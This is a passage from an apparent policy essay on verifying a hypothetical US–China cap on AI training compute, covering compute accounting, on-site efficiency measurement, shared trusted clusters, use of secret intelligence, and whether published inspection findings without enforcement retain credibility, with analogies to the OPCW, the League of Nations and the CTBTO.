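Genuine records of three models would not prove that the centre did nothing else. Inspectors would have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done in the time, a method known as compute accounting. Over 8.8 days, the centre's 10,000 chips could perform at most 7.5×10^24 FLOP. If they achieved 40 per cent of that, the three declared runs account for all the computing done. If they achieved 50 per cent, the records omit 7.5×10^23 FLOP, enough to take one of the three models to 1.75 times the cap. To rule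 out by this method alone that one model exceeded the cap by more than 10 per cent, inspectors would have to know the chips' efficiency to within about 3 per cent.

No one can do that reliably yet. Baker and colleagues list estimating efficiency and detecting forged code and data among the unsolved problems. The experience of 1988 suggests a way to start on estimating efficiency. Engineers from both countries could train a small model of known size at each declared data centre and record how much power the training used. This would give them a measurement from the site itself instead of an estimate based on other people's chips. They would have to repeat it when the operator changed its chips or software.

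Setting up the trusted cluster may be harder than doing the calculations. China would need to be sure that the cluster did not leak the operator's code and data to American intelligence, and the company in Texas would want the same protection from China. Scher and Thiergart call shared computers of this kind "a tall order". Both governments could build and test a small one before agreeing on any limit.

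#### Using secret intelligence

American intelligence would remain important, especially for finding undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find such evidence harder to verify. The United States could still use it to tell inspectors where to look, by naming a building or some hours in the operator's logs without explaining its choice. Inspectors would then collect their own evidence, which they could show to everyone.

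The request might reveal a source. If the United States asked only about the early hours of the fourth day, China could guess what the United States knew. Inspectors could hide the request among a larger number of random checks, though this would take some extra computing. If they found nothing, the United States would have to decide whether its source was wrong or the operator had fooled the inspectors.

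### Publishing facts without a verdict

In the invented case, the inspectorate could publish its measurements on a fixed schedule, without a vote by its governing board. It might report that the chips ran under heavy load for 8.8 days, that the operator declared three models, and that the inspectors asked for the saved copies on the fourth day. It would then report the result of the checks, or that the operator had still not supplied the copies two weeks later. The inspectorate would not call this a violation, and no government could veto the notice.

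Inspectors could report a refusal to cooperate as they would any other fact. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also make the refusal itself a procedural violation. An innocent operator would then have more reason to open its records, because silence would no longer leave the dispute unchanged. To protect companies' trade secrets, the notice should give the results of the checks but not the code or data.

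Inspectors can still imply guilt by choosing which facts to publish. They could truthfully report that the power readings were consistent with one oversized run and leave out that they were also consistent with three lawful ones. They should list the innocent explanations they tested and state how large a violation their instruments could have missed. Staff from both countries could have a few days to check a draft for errors and add comments, but no power to delay publication.

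Some inspectors do say who committed a violation. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators that had blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack. The following June the Chemical Weapons Convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for such attacks in Syria. Its investigators later blamed Syrian government forces for several, and in April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights. A treaty's members can therefore authorise inspectors to assign blame without the Security Council. But Syria could not block that decision, whereas the United States and China would each have to agree to such a power before an AI agreement existed. They would probably find a duty to publish measurements easier to accept.

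### Do unpunished findings discredit the inspectors?

Critics of inspection without enforcement can point to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League sent a commission led by Britain's Lord Lytton, which rejected Japan's claim of self-defence. In February 1933 the League's assembly adopted the commission's conclusions by 42 votes to 1, but its members imposed no sanctions. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria. Other governments could see that a finding against them might have few consequences, and Italy invaded Ethiopia two years later.

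Something similar could happen to an AI inspectorate. If it published evidence of a Chinese training run far above the cap and nobody responded, American companies would ask why they should comply. The findings might even speed up the agreement's collapse, since governments can more easily overlook a violation that only their intelligence services know about.

The League's covenant, however, committed members to defend one another against aggression, and Lytton's report exposed their unwillingness to do so. If an inspectorate promises only to measure and publish, it has not failed when governments ignore its findings, though the agreement itself might fail. The CTBTO kept its sensors running for decades without a treaty in force, and experts on several continents still used its data when the United States accused China in 2026.

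Russia's behaviour also suggests that findings matter to the accused. It used its veto to close the North Korea panel and has stood for the OPCW's executive council every year since losing its seat. It probably would not have done either if published findings and lost votes did it no harm. That harm has not been enough to change its conduct much, though. North Korean weapons kept reaching Russia after the first reports about them, and Ukraine continued to report gas attacks after the OPCW had confirmed the presence of CS tear gas.

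The effect of an inspection record depends on what the governments that read it can withhold from the violator. In the Chinese version of the invented case, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be important readers because their companies supply advanced chips or the machines and parts needed to make them. Neutral evidence of a violation could persuade their governments to keep or tighten export controls that cost their companies sales. The same governments would be very reluctant to withhold supplies from the United States after a violation in Texas. China would therefore gain less than the United States from an honest inspectorate, and might ask for something else in return for accepting one.
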